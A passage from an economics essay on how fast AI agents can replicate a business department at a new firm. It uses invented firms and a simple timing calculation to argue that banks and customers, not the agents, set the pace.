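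Reed argues more broadly that AI systems in a data center cannot simulate a market, because the relevant facts about what people want do not exist until those people respond to an actual offer. He is writing about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence, and he warns that he makes some bold claims flippantly. For a copied firm, the argument seems too strong if it means that the first site's experience is useless, since office managers in two cities want many of the same things and Epic's deterioration model kept its average accuracy at new hospitals. The argument is more convincing about the particular responses that matter most to a new branch, such as whether the hospital will forgive the reminder.

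Outside parties can also set the pace. Suppose, again as an invented example, that copying the agents takes Birch 1 day, connecting its records takes 10, its bank needs 30 to approve automated payments, and its largest customer needs 60 to approve the new arrangement. If all four can proceed at once, the time until the department is fully running is

T = max(1, 10, 30, 60) = 60 days

If better agents connect the records in one day instead of ten, T is still 60. If each step has to wait for the one before, the total falls only from 101 days to 92.

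The bank and the customer may eventually use their own agents and reply within minutes, which would remove most of this delay. But each would still decide in its own interest. The bank relied on Alder's finances and record when it approved automated payments there. It has no reason to treat that decision as binding when identical agents apply on behalf of Birch, whose accounts may be in much worse order.

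Alder could lend its reputation to the copied department, much as a franchisor does, by letting Birch use its name and promising to pay for any billing errors. Birch's customers would then have a reason to trust the department before it has a record of its own. But Alder would be paying for mistakes caused by Birch's missing order numbers, and a serious one could make Alder's own customers start checking their invoices again.
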